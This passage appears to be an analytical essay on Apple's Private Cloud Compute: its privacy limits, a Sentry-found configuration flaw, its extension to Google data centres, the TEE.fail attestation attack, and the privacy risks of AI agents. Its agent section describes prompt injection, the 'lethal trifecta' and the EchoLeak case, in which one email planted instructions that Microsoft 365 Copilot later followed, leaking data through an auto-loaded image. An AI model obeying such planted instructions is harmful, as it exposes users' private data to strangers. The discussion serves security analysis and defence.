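Other features still run entirely on the device, including Call Context, which finds a booking number when the user phones an airline, and the model that decides which notifications are urgent. Apple is also still developing local models. *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27*, Tsai's collection of reactions from June 2026, includes a report that the most advanced one needs 12 GB of memory, which rules out the standard iPhone 17. One commenter there expected Apple to promote PCC for the models people would really want to use, but accepted that a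 mixture of device and cloud was necessary.

Each PCC request costs Apple money, while a local one runs on hardware and electricity that the customer has paid for. This gives Apple a reason to keep simple tasks on the phone, and it has set daily limits on features that use server models. But Apple also offers higher limits with most paid iCloud+ plans, so the cloud features can now bring in revenue.

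Green was right that Apple would move more processing to servers, at least for images and Siri, both of which now rely on server models. But Apple has not gone as far as "Outsource everything!", the phrase he used in the thread.

### Other people's messages

Even perfect settings on one person's device would give the other people in a conversation no say, a problem Green raised in January 2025. End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable to everyone except the participants' devices and anyone the participants or their devices share it with. Green asked readers to imagine a WhatsApp group in which one friend turns on a service that uploads that friend's incoming messages. The encryption would still work as designed, but a server would have the text without the sender's agreement.

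Someone might only have to press a button to send another person's words to a PCC node. If they ask Mail to summarise a long email about the sender's divorce, the sender gets no notice, and the request appears only in the report on the recipient's device. After Apple turned the features on by default, the recipient might not have made much of a choice either.

Apple reduces the problem by using local models for message previews, so a message does not go to PCC just to be shortened for the lock screen. The new Siri may make the problem worse, because Apple advertises that it can search a user's messages, emails and photos, many of which come from other people, and lists Siri AI among the features that rely on server models.

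EFF describes a similar case with the older Siri, where research showed that dictating a WhatsApp message sends the text to Apple as well as to WhatsApp. Apple replied that this was expected behaviour for apps that connect to Siri in this way, and that it does not store the transcript unless the user has opted in. The sender can choose to type the message instead, but the recipient has no setting that would keep the conversation from Apple.

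Green called this a question of informed consent and warned readers not to expect the law to protect them. He thought some companies would explain the practice well to earn trust, while others in the United States would bury the user's consent in terms of service that nobody reads. A user who did read the terms still could not consent for everyone else in the chat.

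## Whom a user of cloud AI still has to trust

Green leaned in favour of PCC in 2024 partly because the likely alternative was an ordinary AI service. He made the comparison again in January 2025, in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*. At a company like OpenAI, he wrote, employees can presumably log in to the servers that process people's data, so Apple's approach was "obviously much better".

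A copyright lawsuit that year showed another advantage of PCC. The New York Times was suing OpenAI, and the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) reported that the judge lifted most of this obligation in October, but OpenAI still had to produce 20 million chats. A PCC node should have no old chats to produce. A court could order Apple to start keeping chats, but Apple would then have to change the software and add the new version to the public log.

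Green still considered PCC far weaker than encryption, partly because it gathers a huge amount of valuable data in one place. He didn't think Apple could have avoided this by computing on encrypted data. The best current methods can run only very small models that even a weak phone could run by itself, so there would be little reason to use a server.

### A flaw in Apple's own software

Green's third doubt in 2024 was that experts might miss flaws in the hardware, the attestation system or the software. A researcher at the security firm Sentry has since found a serious flaw in the software, and Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a mistake in the program that sets up a PCC node when it starts. An attacker who could supply the node's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect the node's performance data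 to an outside server.

Such an attacker would probably already need access to Apple's internal systems, but PCC is supposed to withstand dishonest insiders. The flaw was in software Apple had approved, so a phone would not have detected it by checking the node's hash against the log.

Green had doubted the arrangements for researchers, but in this case they worked. The researcher found the flaw with Apple's Virtual Research Environment, and Apple's published source code even showed an empty function where a configuration check should have been.

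### PCC in Google's data centres

Apple complicated the hardware question in June 2026 by extending PCC to Google's data centres. Until then, PCC had run only on Apple's chips in Apple's own buildings. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, as saying that most of Apple's server models still run on Apple silicon. The most capable one, AFM Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors at Google and handles complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Google's data centres may therefore receive some of the most personal requests, because an agent often needs to read a user's messages and calendar.

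The new servers combine protections from three companies. Intel's TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the software managing the server cannot read it. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends this protection to the graphics processors that run the model. Google's Titan chip checks that the machine started with the right software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

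Apple supplements these protections with a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of every Google machine in PCC, to guard against tampered hardware entering the fleet. For components that an attacker could use to steal data, it requires attestations based on at least two independent vendors' hardware. It also keeps the keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

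| Task | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the main processors | Apple | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Certifying that critical hardware is genuine | Apple | At least two independent vendors |
| Guarding the machines | Apple | Google |
| Approving the software | Apple | Apple |

Adding companies makes some attacks harder and others easier. Suppose, for illustration, that two vendors' protections each have a 1% chance of failing, independently. A forger who has to defeat both has a 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, chance of success. But if a request passes through both vendors' chips and a flaw in either could expose it, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

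### What the physical attacks showed

Researchers had already broken the Intel protections on machines they could open. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, that uses a device the researchers built for under $1,000. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. An earlier team had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

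The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used these patterns to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false attestations for software running without protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, so two vendors' attestations do not necessarily fail independently.

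Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. A software update cannot fix the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel would have to change the encryption hardware inside the processor. It also explains that guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to install a device in the machine.

Apple's measures address part of this. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places, and Apple's ledger could be used to do that. A key extracted from a second-hand server should then be useless against PCC. Requiring attestations from two vendors should also stop someone who has only an Intel key, as long as both attestations are tied to the same machine. Apple's announcement does not explain how it ties them.

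Users still have to trust Google to guard the servers on the ledger, since its staff can physically reach them. Google also makes Titan, so if Titan is one of the two required sources, Google controls half of the safeguard against itself. Apple says its rule against targeting individuals also applies at Google, which would still make it hard to choose a victim.

Outsiders could not check most of this at first. Apple said in June that the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the updated security guide was not yet out. The outside audit of how Apple prepares PCC servers covered a period before the expansion. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* fairly concluded in June that people largely had to take Apple's word for the security of the Google arrangement until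 Apple opened it to inspection.

Green also found the details "just a bit vague". In *The future of Siri*, published on 9 June 2026, he left experts to argue whether the system could keep out Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group. But he thought it was probably good enough to stop Apple and Google from reading people's data, which is what most people worry about.

### An agent that plans a dinner

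Green was more nervous about what happens after a model has read the data. He imagines a user asking an AI agent to arrange a business dinner for six. The agent searches the user's messages to learn when the guests are free and what they can eat. One of them, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. The agent then finds a restaurant with a free table, books it and sends the invitations.

PCC protects the first part of this job, in which a model reads the messages and works out what the guests need. Green compares a model that does only this to an assistant locked in a windowless room with no phone or internet. The data is safe, but the assistant can do little more than summarise messages and draft replies.

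To find the restaurant, the agent has to send a query to a search engine or to another company's model. An efficient agent might upload thirty facts about the guests and ask for somewhere that suits them all. The messages those facts came from might also reveal that Mike is having an affair. Even if every server works perfectly, the user has to hope that the agent leaves this out.

Green worries first about the company that designs the agent or runs the search service. Advertising companies would like to know what people write in private messages, but users don't want them to read those messages. An agent could put the same information into its search queries, and a company that built both the agent and the search engine could decide how much those queries revealed.

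Apple's executives had partly answered this the day before Green's post. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that Siri did not use Google Search and that questions about current events went to Apple's own World Knowledge Service. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, also quotes him as saying that users' requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone."

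This is a good answer to the fear that Google would collect the queries, but it makes Apple both the designer of the agent and the operator of the search service, the combination Green considered best for exploiting users' data. Federighi's promise about storage applies to PCC but not to every web search. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy* terms, dated October 2026, Siri may send Apple all or part of a request when it needs information from the web, and Apple may store what it receives.

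Apple does not link these searches to the user's account, but it uses them to improve its search models. It may also send a small random sample of queries to other search tools for testing. Mike's allergy could therefore end up in Apple's search records, although without the user's name. A detailed query could still identify people. Nothing in the terms suggests that Apple sends more facts than a search needs, but users have no easy way to check.

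In *AppleStorm*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Magid (2025) showed that the older Siri sent messaging data and information about active apps to ordinary Apple servers outside PCC.

Green writes that no cryptographic method can protect people from an agent whose instructions are to upload their facts to Google. That is true of open-ended searches, but cryptography can hide some simpler ones. Apple uses private information retrieval, which fetches a record from a database without revealing which record the device wanted. In a simple version, the device sends one encrypted number for each record, a 1 for the record it wants and a 0 for all the others. The server multiplies each record d by its encrypted number and adds up the results:

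Enc(0)·d₁ + Enc(1)·d₂ + Enc(0)·d₃ = Enc(d₂)

The device decrypts the answer and gets the second record. The position of the 1 stays hidden from the server, but the server has to process every record each time. This method suits a fixed collection, such as the ready-made images Apple offers through it. It would not let a search engine or a large model answer an open-ended question about where six people should eat.

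**Strangers.** Green's second worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page to make an AI system follow their instructions. He borrows Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The dinner agent has all three. A stranger's email could tell it to copy private messages into an invitation, even if PCC ran the model securely.

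Scientific American describes a 2025 case in which the company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. One email could plant instructions that Copilot would follow later, when the user asked about something else. Data could then leak through an image that the software loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

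**Governments.** An agent that can read everything on a phone and send messages could also report crimes. Green argues that British rules for encrypted messengers already require something similar, and that EU officials have proposed comparable measures. The United Kingdom can also order companies to change their systems. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so a company could choose to look for crimes and report the serious ones. Apple proposed a similar system in 2021 to detect images of child sexual abuse.

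Green had raised this problem in January 2025, when he imagined the police asking someone's agent whether its owner was cheating on their taxes. He noted that the problem would remain even if the model ran on the phone, because it depends on who is allowed to question the agent. PCC does protect users against government demands for records of past requests, because it should have no such records, but it cannot protect them from a law that openly requires their agent to report them.

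### Limiting what an agent may send

Green's argument shows that private inference is not enough to make an agent safe, but it can still be useful. The same agent on ordinary servers would face the same three threats, and the company running the servers could read the messages too. Green accepts that private inference probably works as intended against that company. He calls the company "a very small piece of any agentic system", which may be too dismissive, since he argued in 2024 that it was many people's biggest adversary.

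Some of the remaining risk also looks reducible. Willison's combination is dangerous only when all three parts are present. An assistant is not much use without private data, and strangers will keep sending emails, so restricting what the agent can send out is the most practical option.

For the dinner, ordinary software outside the model could limit the restaurant search to a date, an area, the number of guests and a list of ingredients to avoid. The search would still reveal Mike's allergy, but it would have no field for his affair. The user could approve the invitations before the agent sent them. This would help against a careless agent or a malicious email, although people may approve messages without reading them.

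Apple could enforce such limits in its system orchestrator, the software that coordinates Siri's requests, which already controls access to personal data and to actions inside apps. Apple says it tries to identify which data a model needs, but that limits only what the model receives, not what the agent later sends to others. Users can also cut off some of Siri's access to their data, as Klosowski explains.

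Strict limits make an agent less useful. Green mentions a "lockdown mode" that OpenAI had just introduced, which stops ChatGPT from searching the web to reduce the risk that it uploads sensitive documents. An agent in that mode could not look for a restaurant. EchoLeak also shows that the limits have to cover every way data can leave, including automatic ones such as loading an image. The limits also offer little protection from governments, which could order the company to make an exception.

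### How the idea spread

In January 2025, Green hoped that other companies would copy PCC. Meta soon introduced a similar system, Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users run AI on their messages without Meta being able to read them. Google followed with Private AI Compute, which runs on the company's own AI chips. Google Cloud also gives business customers tools to check a server's attestation before they send it an encrypted prompt.

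The case for making such systems the norm is strong. A company cannot leak or hand over conversations it never kept. Private systems can also make AI models harder to steal, which gives companies a selfish reason to adopt them.

The quality varies, though. When Trail of Bits audited Meta's system, it found a fault that could have let a malicious server identify users, and rated the lack of reproducible builds as a serious problem. Apple has tried to set a standard for comparing these systems. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, proposed four levels:

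- Level 0 relies mainly on the company's policies.
- Level 1 adds sealed servers that outsiders can audit.
- Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous access and protection against targeting individuals.
- Level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and sophisticated attacks that infer data from a machine's behaviour.

The scale is useful for judging how well a company protects a request on its servers. It does not cover what an agent sends elsewhere afterwards, so an agent could run on a Level 3 system and still send information about Mike to a search engine.

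Companies may also build in exceptions. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that OpenAI itself could not read them. But it also planned automated checks that could pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. Many people would support that exception, but it would also create the kind of reporting system Green fears, and a government could demand that it report more kinds of cases.

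Google is now moving away from one of PCC's central ideas, that a server should keep no data from a request after answering it. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a protected memory that stays on the server. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) explains that this memory would let assistants maintain continuity across a person's devices. Three months before the announcement, Green had warned that an agent's memory of useful facts could itself be highly sensitive. An attacker targeting a stateless server has to catch a request while the server is processing it, whereas a lasting memory would have to stay secure for as long as Google kept it.
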